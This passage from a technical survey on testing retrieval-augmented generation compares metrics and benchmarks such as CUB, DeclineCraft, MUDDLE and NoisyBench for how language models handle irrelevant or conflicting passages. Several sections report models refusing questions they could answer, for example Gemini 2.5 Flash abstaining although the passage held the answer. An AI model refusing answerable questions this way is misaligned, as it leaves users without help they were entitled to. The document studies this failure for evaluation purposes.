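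Adding noise at random can also remove the answer from the retrieved text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which each retrieved chunk has a set probability of being replaced by a random chunk from the collection. This keeps the number of chunks constant, but if only one chunk has the answer and the probability is 40%, that chunk will be missing in about 40% of runs. In those runs, even a perfect reader would fail the questions it couldn't answer from memory. Testers should report accuracy separately for the runs in which the answer remained.

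### Doing no worse than without retrieval

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, argue that contexts built for a test don't resemble real search results. They took 1,500 questions from three public datasets and gave 11 models whatever passages two search systems returned from Wikipedia. Each model answered with no passages and with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 passages, presented in the original order, reversed and shuffled.

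Let $f(q,k,o)$ be 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly with $k$ passages in order $o$, and 0 if not, and let $f(q,0)$ be the result without passages. Their three measures are:

- **No-degradation rate (NDR):** the share of runs with passages in which $f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)$.
- **Retrieval size robustness (RSR):** the share of runs in which the result is at least as good as with every smaller number of passages in the same order. The runs with five passages serve only as a baseline.
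- **Retrieval order robustness (ROR):** the average of $1 - 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $f$ across the three orders for one question and one number of passages.

All 11 models scored above 80% on every measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers can use retrieval without worrying much that it will hurt performance.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because a poor model can score perfectly on all three measures. NDR counts a question as a success if the model gets it wrong both with and without passages, so a model that got everything wrong would score 100% on all three. So would a model that ignored its passages and always gave the same answers from memory. NDR also misses some overinclusion. In the election example, a model that switches from "Joe Biden" to "Hubert Humphrey" replaces one wrong answer with another,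 which NDR does not count as degradation.

NDR also depends on how much the model knew to begin with. Take two invented models and 1,000 questions:

| | Right without passages | Of these, lost with passages | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 200 | 80 (40%) | 92% |
| Large model | 600 | 120 (20%) | 88% |

The large model loses a smaller share of its correct answers, but its NDR is lower because it had more correct answers to begin with. Cao and colleagues give this explanation for why some larger models scored worse than smaller ones, such as Llama 3 70B compared with Llama 3 8B. Yigit-Sert's override rate avoids the problem by dividing only by the number of questions the model answered correctly without retrieval.

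With three orders and answers that are either right or wrong, any disagreement gives $\sigma \approx 0.47$ and a score of about 0.06 on the order measure (ROR). An ROR of 90% therefore means that changing the order changed the result in about 11% of cases.

These losses can be large enough to change which model scores higher. Mistral-Large beat o3-mini without retrieval. With retrieval, it scored below both o3-mini and its own result from memory, because it lost correct answers on about 14% of the questions. Cao and colleagues calculate that it would have gained about 12 percentage points and overtaken o3-mini if retrieval had never made its answers worse.

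For most models, accuracy generally rose with the number of passages. But *A Systems-Level Analysis* reports other settings in which retrieving more text lowered accuracy, even though it made the context more likely to contain the answer.

The measures can detect the two errors to this extent:

| Measure | Contextual overinclusion | Contextual ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{Ro}$ | yes, mixed with abstentions and inventions | no |
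| RGB accuracy | yes, beside a passage with the answer | rarely, because the questions are too recent |
| RGB rejection rate | yes, mixed with answers from memory | no |
| NDR | only if the memory answer was right | no |
| RSR and ROR | only if it varies with the number or order of passages | only if it varies in the same way |

### Two models with opposite faults

None of these measures can replace adherence. Imagine one model that always answers from memory and another that always copies an answer from the context:

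| | Always answers from memory | Always copies |
|---|---|---|
| Noise robustness, $R_{Ro}$ | 100% | 0% |
| Adherence, $R_{Ad}$ | 0% | 100% |
| Ignorance, conflicting contexts | 100% | 0% |
| Overinclusion, irrelevant contexts | 0% | 100% |
| Average of $R_{Ro}$ and $R_{Ad}$ | 50% | 50% |

Someone who compared the models only by $R_{Ro}$ would choose the one that makes retrieval pointless. The average wouldn't help them choose either, because it is the same for both models.

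The second column is for a copying model that picks the right passage. If the model took a name from one of four passages at random, its adherence would be about 25%, and the other 75% of its replies to conflicting contexts would be overinclusion rather than ignorance.

Real models can come close to these extremes. The CUB benchmark by Hagström and colleagues includes CounterFact, a set of one-sentence facts such as "Athens, the capital city of Greece", some of them altered. With the default prompt, two models scored:

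| | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.4% | 2.6% | 92.4% | 64.8% |

"Gold" contexts contain the correct answer, and both models did almost perfectly on them. They had opposite results on the other two kinds of context, and their averages still differ by only about three points. (Command A's failures on irrelevant contexts may include mistakes other than copying.)

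These scores depend heavily on the prompt as well as the model. On CounterFact, the default prompt didn't tell the model to rely on the stated fact, so GPT-4.1 mini violated no instruction when it kept its own answer. With a prompt selected for the task, the same model scored 100.0% on conflicting contexts and 78.3% on irrelevant ones.

### Why a model can do well on both

$R_{Ad}$ and $R_{Ro}$ are defined on different kinds of context, and the right behaviour in one kind doesn't rule out the right behaviour in the other. A model would score 100% on both if it could always tell whether an answer follows from the context and which detail is that answer.

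The conflict comes from judging relevance badly. Suppose a model gives each context a relevance score, uses the context if the score is above some cut-off, and otherwise answers from memory. Suppose also that it picks the right detail whenever it uses a conflicting context. With 100 contexts of each kind, and invented numbers:

| | Conflicting contexts used | Irrelevant contexts used | $R_{Ad}$ | $R_{Ro}$ |
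|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 90 | 60 | 90% | 40% |
| High cut-off | 60 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| More accurate scores | 90 | 20 | 90% | 80% |

Moving the cut-off improves one rate at the expense of the other. Better judgement can improve both.

Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained a model on examples that discourage ignorance and examples that discourage overinclusion in irrelevant contexts, and varied the ratio of the two from 0.2 to 5. More examples against ignorance raised adherence and lowered robustness, while more examples against overinclusion did the reverse. Yet training with equal numbers improved both rates compared with the models without this training. On their SQuAD 2.0 test, Baichuan2-7B rose from 43.5% adherence and 9.8% robustness to 80.6% and 38.8%, and Llama-2-13B rose from 52.7% and 12.0% to 76.1% and 44.6%. Robustness was still poor,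 so these models remained far from judging relevance perfectly. Another method, which adjusts the model's word probabilities, made both rates worse for Baichuan2-7B, lowering adherence to 35.8% and robustness to 7.5%.

Cao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they put the model's answer from memory into the prompt as a draft before it read the passages. This consistently raised their robustness scores, but it also seemed to limit the highest accuracy the model could reach with retrieval. Both effects are expected from a change that mostly makes the model stick to its memory.

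### The trade-off in CUB

CUB is the broadest test of whether existing methods escape the trade-off. Hagström and colleagues tested seven techniques on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, including six versions of Qwen2.5. The techniques were fine-tuning, selected prompts, a "multi-agent" method that has the model check relevance and faithfulness as separate tasks, two ways of suppressing parts of the network (PH3), and two ways of adjusting word probabilities (COIECD and ACD). Not every technique can be applied to every model, so they tested the three models available through an API with only the prompts and the multi-agent method.

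The test sets contain 2,499 items from CounterFact, 4,945 from Natural Questions and 4,302 from the fact-checking set DRUID. For Natural Questions, a reranker chose the irrelevant context by finding the paragraph that best matched the question on the same Wikipedia page as the answer. This context is much harder to dismiss than an unrelated fact from CounterFact.

For each technique, Hagström and colleagues subtracted the model's ordinary score from its score with the technique. Averaged over models and kinds of context, the differences were close to zero on both realistic datasets, Natural Questions and DRUID. Techniques that helped with conflicting contexts tended to hurt with irrelevant ones, and vice versa. Hagström and colleagues conclude that no existing technique handles both well.

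An average over models leaves out a good deal, however. Here are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Natural Questions:

| | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 77.3% | 66.7% | 39.7% |
| ACD | 75.7% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.2% | 69.2% | 46.3% |

ACD shows the trade-off, gaining 18 points on irrelevant contexts and losing almost 11 on conflicting ones. Fine-tuning improved all three scores, including for the 7-billion-parameter base model. Across the eight fine-tuned models, the average gain on Natural Questions was only about 2 points, and this near-zero average is partly the result of gains and losses offsetting each other. All five base models improved, by 1.8 to 13.0 points, while all three models that were already instruction-tuned got worse, by 2.2 to 7.4 points.

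Hagström and colleagues also looked for combinations of model and technique that no other combination beats on both *faithfulness* and *robustness*. They define faithfulness as the average of the scores on gold and conflicting contexts, and robustness as the score on irrelevant contexts. The first four rows below are the best combinations for Natural Questions, and the last row comes from their full results. The table includes the score on conflicting contexts because it is the closest to $R_{Ad}$.

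| Model and technique | Faithfulness | Conflicting only | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning | 74.2% | 69.2% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ACD | 67.7% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ACD | 65.9% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, multi-agent | 59.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4.1, multi-agent | 63.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% |

From the first row to the fourth, robustness rises by 27 points and faithfulness falls by 15. The published list includes no API models, and GPT-4.1 with the multi-agent method beats the fourth entry on both measures. The apparent limit in the list therefore does not hold for all the models tested.

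Faithfulness also overstates how well a model follows its context, because gold contexts often agree with the model's memory. On CounterFact, GPT-4.1 mini has a faithfulness of 51% but followed only 2.6% of the conflicting contexts. GPT-4.1 followed only 45.7% of the conflicting contexts, so it no longer beats the small Qwen model on both measures if only those contexts are used.

On CounterFact, the trade-off nearly disappears for GPT-4.1, the strongest model. With a selected prompt, it scored 95.6% on conflicting contexts and 94.0% on irrelevant ones, compared with 49.2% and 56.0% on Natural Questions. The multi-agent method, which records whether the model considers each context relevant, gives a likely reason. GPT-4.1 recognised every irrelevant context in CounterFact but only 47.5% of those in Natural Questions. The true figure for Natural Questions may be higher, because some of its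 supposedly irrelevant contexts probably do contain the answer, as a check by Hagström and colleagues suggested. Even so, the trade-off is worst where relevance is hardest to judge, as the cut-off example predicts.

A model's memory can interfere with its judgement of whether a context is relevant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct labelled only 10.7% of the conflicting CounterFact contexts as relevant. Models often labelled such contexts irrelevant because the stated fact was wrong, even though the prompt told them to set their own knowledge aside. A relevance check of this kind will cause contextual ignorance when the context conflicts with the model's memory.

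Confidence in memory had mixed effects. When models assigned a higher probability to their memory answer, they kept that answer more often with irrelevant contexts from Natural Questions (a correlation of 0.37) and followed conflicting CounterFact contexts less often (−0.44). For conflicting contexts from Natural Questions, the correlation between confidence and following the context was slightly positive (0.09). CUB's artificial CounterFact sentences therefore support the idea that a strong memory makes a model resist conflicting context, but its Wikipedia paragraphs from Natural Questions do not.

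CUB's design limits how far these results generalize. It gives the model one context at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick one useful passage out of several, which is the normal situation in RAG. It leaves out reasoning models, contexts of more than about 4,000 tokens and languages other than English. DRUID's test set has only about 17 irrelevant contexts, so a single reply changes that score by almost 6 points. The newest models CUB tests date from the spring of 2025. CUB is good evidence that a technique tested on one kind of context can hurt performance on another, but weaker evidence about how well current models perform.

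### Steady accuracy can hide changed answers

Irrelevant text may change many of a model's answers while leaving its overall accuracy unchanged. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Robustness* by putting long stretches of meaningless text before benchmark questions. They compared how often a model answered each question correctly in 20 runs with the text and 20 without it.

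Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Question | Right without the text | Right with the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | −40 points |
| B | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +40 points |
| C | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| D | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 |

Accuracy is 60% both times, so the overall change is zero. *Instability*, the average size of the change regardless of direction, is $(40 + 40 + 0 + 0)/4 = 20$ points. *Worst-tail degradation*, the average loss among the worst-affected questions, is 40 points for the worst quarter, which here is just question A.

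On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 78.0%, and the added text changed it by 0.0 points. But instability was 4.3 points, and the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 19.7 points on average. Both figures exclude the variation that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang would expect from repeated runs alone. Without that correction, instability would be 6.5 points, which overstates the effect by half.

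Newer models vary widely in their robustness to noise. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, and it lost between 4 and 12 points on the worst tenth of questions. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53 points on the worst tenth of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so one model's fragile questions are little help in predicting another's. Step-by-step reasoning on MMLU-Pro reduced GPT-4.1's instability to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, a low level of reasoning brought most of the benefit, and accuracy on some questions still fell sharply at the highest level.

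These flips may not be overinclusion. Most of the added text was random letter strings, which have no names or dates to copy. GPT-5.4 also changed its answers after random web pages and unrelated questions and answers, but the experiment didn't trace any of those answers to the added text. This matters for RAG tests because a passage can change an answer merely by being there. If a model drops its memory answer after an irrelevant passage, the tester can rerun the question several times with meaningless text of the same length instead. If the answer changes about as often, the passage's content probably isn't the cause.

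## What tests of language models have found

When given irrelevant passages, models wrongly answer some questions they can answer without any passages, and refuse to answer others. How much their scores fall depends heavily on the test. In one test, adding four whole distracting documents lowered a model's score by less than six percentage points, while in another, hard distractors lowered a different model's score by about fifty. The researchers mostly didn't compare each reply with both the model's answer from memory and the passages, so their figures measure wrong answers and refusals rather than contextual overinclusion and contextual ignorance.

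### Refusing questions the model could answer

Suppose someone asks when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, and the search returns only a passage dated February 14, 2022, about a new bobsleigh event. Under the fallback rule, a model that knows the date should answer "February 20". Answering "February 14" would be contextual overinclusion. Saying "I don't know" would be an over-refusal rather than either of the two errors.

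The example comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, who measured how often this happens. They sorted questions with SliCK, taking 16 sampled answers to each. HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions were ones the model should answer, and WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions were ones it should refuse. They then added ten passages, picking the irrelevant ones with a search and a reranker so that they would be close to the question. On the questions that Qwen-2.5-7B should have answered, its replies were:

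| Reply | No passages | Ten irrelevant passages | One relevant and nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.3% | 14.5% | 98.7% |
| Wrong | 21.7% | 50.0% | 1.3% |
| Refused | 0.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% |

(The first row is what remains after subtracting the published rates for the other two.)

Wrong answers were more common than refusals, although Zhou and colleagues emphasise the refusals. Some of the wrong answers are probably overinclusion, but the study can't show how many because the researchers scored answers as right or wrong without tracing them to a passage. It can't identify contextual ignorance either, because they didn't set out to make the relevant passage conflict with the model's memory.

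The model's refusals also had little to do with what it knew. The published rates imply that it refused about 37% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 35.5% of those it could have answered. It stopped refusing entirely when given one relevant passage, even alongside nine irrelevant ones.

Under the context-only rule, of course, every refusal in the middle column would be right.

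A user might still be protected if the model were at least less confident when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that was always 50% confident would score 0.25. One of their measures of confidence is the share of the 16 samples that agree with the most common answer. With refusals left out, it gave these scores on the two halves of RGB:

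| Model | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant | One relevant, 19 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.075 |

Irrelevant passages made Llama's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Qwen's confidence was already no better a guide than a constant 50%. A relevant passage greatly improved both models' scores, and Qwen's improvement didn't come only from more correct answers. With that passage, Qwen answered 86.3% of all the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 86.3% would have scored about 0.118, noticeably worse than Qwen's 0.078. Doubling the number of irrelevant passages made almost no difference.

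Both models date from 2024 and are small, so the refusal rates may not carry over to current ones.

### Questions that neither memory nor the passages can answer

When an irrelevant passage prompts a model to refuse, the refusal is harmful if the model knows the answer but useful if it doesn't. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested the second case in *DECLINECRAFT*. (This Thakur is not the first author of the NoMIRACL study.) Their benchmark uses the *Minecraft* Wiki, which documents a video game that keeps gaining new items. The search system could reach only the pages as they stood on March 31, 2025. A language model wrote 700 questions that can be answered from those pages and 300, based on pages created later, that can't.

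One of the 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the item appeared on the wiki only in July 2025. The older pages give values for leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so the search returns passages that are hard irrelevant in the strict sense. The benchmark makes such results more likely by opening each question with a short scene from the game, such as riding a horse towards a fence. Removing the scenes raised the rate of correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4% across ten models.

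The prompt let models use their own knowledge as well as the passages and told them to refuse if the answer wasn't there, which is close to the mixed rule. It therefore mattered whether the models had already learned about the new items. To check, Thakur and colleagues compared published training cut-offs and asked the 300 questions without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored highest at 19.8%, although its knowledge stops in June 2024. It must have guessed from older items that work in a similar way, and a lucky guess counts as a failure to abstain. No model without a published cut-off scored higher, so there was no sign that any of them had seen the new pages.

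The study covers 27 models. Thirteen of them can run with step-by-step thinking on or off, which gives 40 configurations. A judge model sorted the replies to the unanswerable questions into three groups, and on a sample of 70 replies it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 96% of the time. The averages were:

| Reply to an unanswerable question | No retrieval | One search | Repeated search |
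|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it lacks the answer | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denies that the item exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answers anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |

Only the first row counts as correct abstention. Denials get no credit because an item may exist even if the model has never seen it. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. This standard is reasonable for a system whose documents go out of date, but it is strict because the prompt didn't include a warning that the game might contain newer items.

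The last row mixes contextual overinclusion with invention. GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the archetypes (variants) of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. Without retrieval, it invented three. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found the page on a different creature, the Magma Cube, claimed that the two were the same and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes, which is overinclusion. The three labels don't distinguish these two errors, so the 29.8% is only an upper limit on overinclusion after one search. The benchmark isn't designed to detect contextual ignorance, because it doesn't compare wrong answers to answerable questions with the model's answers from memory.

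Models differed enormously. The middle three columns of this table give the rate of correct abstention, and the last two cover the answerable questions after one search:

| Model | No retrieval | One search | Repeated search | Attempted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no thinking | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
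| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 97.4% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% | 98.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 33.0% | 24.7% | 99.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

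Gemini 2.5 Flash leads on abstention partly because it also abstains on answerable questions. Asked which mob (creature) frightens a cave spider, it replied that the context didn't contain the answer, though the top passage says that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos". Gemma 4 31B abstains almost as often and still attempts nearly all of the answerable questions. Gemma models also helped to check and score the benchmark, but the Gemma judge of accuracy favored its own family by only about one point. The two Qwen models at the bottom answer well when the context contains the answer but rarely abstain when it doesn't.

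Changing the prompt matters as much as changing the model. Thakur and colleagues took a sample of the questions, supplied only the top passage for each and used a context-only prompt from another benchmark. Nine configurations declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% of the answerable ones under the prompt that allows answers from memory. Many of the extra refusals were correct under the context-only rule, because the top passage was the question's source only 46% of the time.

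### Distractors beside the right document

Working retrieval systems often return the right document along with others that resemble it. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with whole documents instead of short passages. They used 270 questions about 85 long PDFs, including research papers and financial reports, and always kept the source document in the prompt. They then added two or four documents on the same topic, or two or four random ones. The random documents were on-topic distractors for other questions, so both groups had similar lengths. With four distractors, a typical prompt grew from about 116,000 characters to more than 360,000.

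| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and two on topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and four on topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

The losses are small. The clearest is GPT-5 mini's fall of 5.6 points with four on-topic documents ($p = 0.008$), which amounts to 15 questions out of 270. Grok 4.3 lost 6.2 points in the same condition, while Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed. When Luo and colleagues combined the results for two and four documents, on-topic documents hurt GPT-5 mini more than random ones of similar length ($p = 0.016$). For the other two models, the kind of document that gave the lower score changed between two documents and four, so the evidence that topic matters more than length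 comes from one model and a single run.

MUDDLE can't show which error caused the losses. Models were instructed to use only the documents and to reply "Not answerable" if the answer was missing, and the judge marked every refusal wrong. A model could therefore have lost a point through overinclusion from a distractor, over-refusal or a misreading of the source. Contextual ignorance would also go unnoticed, because the test included no run without documents.

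Some distractors may contain a legitimate answer. Luo and colleagues screened research papers for use as distractors by having a model answer each question from a paper's title and abstract. They removed the paper if the model's answer matched the correct one, so a paper that gave a different but legitimate answer would pass. They then reviewed the items manually and flagged 42 of 274 for repair.

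*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reported far larger losses on its benchmark, NoisyBench, which adds distractors to eleven existing datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment (here, social bias and attitudes such as a wish to survive) and tool use. Each of the benchmark's 2,766 questions appears in four settings: alone, with random documents, with unrelated chat histories and with a hard distractor. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with chats and 38.3% with hard distractors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, 80.6% with hard distractors.

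Those percentages are relative falls in a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The small Llama model's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, which accounts for much of its overall fall. With an ordinary average of the same eleven scores, the Llama model's fall would be about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall with hard distractors about 29%.

The three retrieval datasets matter most for RAG. Each cell here gives the score with no distractors, with random documents and with hard distractors, in that order:

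| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.4 / 53.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 / 50.2 / 41.5 | 65.0 / 60.0 / 28.0 | 75.0 / 64.0 / 22.2 |

Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by at most three points. Hard distractors lowered it by about 50 points on two datasets and by fewer than two on the third. But on MultihopRAG, random documents lowered DeepSeek-R1's score much more than hard distractors did.

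These figures would mean little if the hard distractors had replaced the passages with the answers. Lee and colleagues took the distractors for these three datasets from the original benchmarks, but they don't say in their description of the construction whether the relevant passages stayed in the prompt. There are two hints that they did. GPT-OSS 120B scored almost as well on MultihopRAG with hard distractors as without, which would be surprising if the distractors had replaced the relevant passages. Also, the sample prompt for a question about who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often includes a passage naming Serban Ghenea, an engineer and mixer, as the most frequent winner. That passage is either the relevant one or a supposed distractor that answers the question.

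Other details also make the size of the losses uncertain. Where a benchmark had no rule of its own for repeated attempts, Lee and colleagues gave credit if at least one of eight attempts was right, so a model could be misled seven times and still pass. In their later training experiments, Qwen3-30B-A3B starts at 61.0% on MultihopRAG with hard distractors, not 28.0%, although an appendix describes it as the same model. A difference in setup apparently changed the score by more than 30 points. NoisyBench is decent evidence that hard distractors can seriously reduce performance, but I wouldn't rely on its exact figures when planning a product.

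None of NoisyBench's scores identifies either error, but its printed examples show that models can fail in different ways. Two of them come from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias in which the right choice is often that the text doesn't say. In one, the model was given random documents and asked whether a lawyer or a bartender did very well in high school. It chose the lawyer because of a stereotype and used nothing from the documents, so this was not contextual overinclusion. In the other, the model was asked which of two parents, Noor and Miguel, strictly obeys their husband. The hard distractor contained stories about the same people, and the model committed contextual overinclusion by choosing Noor because she accepts her husband's view in one of the stories.

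Lee and colleagues overstate the effect of random text on BBQ scores. They attribute Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% to random distractors, but their results list 60.5% under hard distractors. With random documents, the model scored 90.0%.

### More searching and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning models tools, including a calculator and a retriever for further searches, and let them plan in several steps. These agents did better than the plain models when there were no distractors, but worse with every kind of distractor. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too much on what their tools return, carry early mistakes into later steps and keep searching on the basis of contaminated text. The comparison doesn't test those explanations separately.

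DeclineCraft reports similar results for repeated search, in which the model judged whether its five passages were sufficient and could request up to two more rounds of search. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

Extra text may explain part of the drop in correct abstention under repeated search. Thakur and colleagues also tested 11 models with a single search that returned ten passages instead of five, and average correct abstention fell from 56.8% to 51.7%. With repeated search, it fell to 44.9%. The instructions may also have contributed, because they had the model judge whether the context was sufficient, but not whether it should answer at all.

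A more elaborate search had a similar but weaker effect. Rewriting the query and reranking the results lowered the average rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8%. The rate fell for all 12 models tested, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. This fits Amiraz and colleagues' finding that rerankers leave fewer irrelevant passages near the top but more distracting ones.

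The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they examined. On DeclineCraft without retrieval, turning on thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average across the 13 models that allow it, and more than half of the lost abstentions became denials that the item exists. With one search, the average change was only −0.9 points, but the six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average and the other seven lost 11.6. Reasoning also made GPT-4.1 steadier when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put meaningless text before its questions. So a tester can't assume that a reasoning mode will help or hurt, and should test in the mode the product will use.

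### Larger and newer models

Larger models on DeclineCraft answered more accurately but were no better at admitting that they lacked an answer. These are the rank correlations after one search, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly:

| Comparison | Models | Correlation | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and total parameters | 20 | +0.60 | 0.005 |
| Correct abstention and total parameters | 20 | −0.24 | 0.31 |
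| Correct abstention and parameters active per token | 20 | +0.21 | 0.37 |
| Correct abstention and release month | 27 | −0.16 | 0.42 |

With 20 models, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a modest link with model size could have gone undetected. The results do rule out an improvement with size strong and steady enough for testers to skip this check on a bigger model.

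The result for release date depends on whether denials, in which a model insists that the item isn't real, count as abstentions. If they do, newer models decline more often and so do better (a correlation of +0.47, $p = 0.01$), but they tend to decline by denying that the item exists. Command A and the Qwen3.5 family score almost the same when denials count, at 72.0% and 73.9%. Under the strict count, which excludes denials, they score 69.7% and 35.1%.

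NoisyBench measures the accuracy that models lose to distractors rather than their admissions of ignorance. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally lost less, but the 14-billion and 32-billion models lost nearly the same amount.

All the models tested in NoisyBench date from 2025. The newest models in DeclineCraft are the Gemma 4 models from April 2026, and its closed models are smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. MUDDLE's clearest result comes from GPT-5 mini, which dates from August 2025. The rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would perform, and anyone choosing among those models would need to rerun the tests.

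## Find the cause of the errors

Error rates don't explain why a model goes wrong. Research points to three causes: the examples the model was trained on, how strongly it favors the answer it would give without the passages, and how the network incorporates words from the passages into its computation. These causes can act together, so each is worth checking for.

| Cause | How it leads to contextual ignorance | How it leads to contextual overinclusion | Check |
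|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Target answers don't follow from the passages | Every training passage contains the answer | Read a sample of the examples, or compare the model before and after training |
| Strength of memory | The memory answer is strong | The memory answer is weak | Compute the error rates separately for strong and weak answers |
| Internal computation | Little direct evidence | The model copies context words, and support for the right answer weakens | Compare the scores of the candidate answers, then switch off parts of the network |

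### Training data

Many question-answering datasets pair a question and its true answer with whatever passage a search returned. A model trained on this data is trained to give the true answer even when the passage doesn't contain it. Li and colleagues found that further training an existing model on such data, which they call noisy fine-tuning, leads it to ignore passages.

It helps to ask what would let the model reach the target in each case:

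| Does the passage contain the answer? | Does the model already know it? | What leads to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | the passage |
| Yes | Yes | the passage or memory |
| No | Yes | memory |
| No | No | neither |

The examples in the last row cause much of the model's tendency to ignore passages. The model has to produce an answer that it can't find in the passage or in its memory, and after many such examples it learns that passages have little to do with answers. Li and colleagues give this explanation for why models trained on fewer of these examples followed passages more often.

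Their filtering experiment, described earlier, also included a noisier training set, which is the first row here. The figures show how often each model gave the answer in an altered TriviaQA passage:

| Training data, from most to least noise | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| True answer as the target for every passage | 15% | 37% |
| Memory answer as the target for irrelevant passages, with relevance judged by word matching | 20% | 51% |
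| The same, with stricter filters for relevance | 33% | 54% |
| The same, without TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

The caption of the published table reverses the order of noise, but the text makes clear that the first row has the most. Both models improved at every step without training on conflicts, since none of the four sets included altered passages. However, the rows differ in more than noise, because the first uses different targets and the last leaves out a whole dataset.

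Noisy fine-tuning can contribute to both errors. It made the models more likely to ignore their passages, yet also much worse at resisting irrelevant ones.

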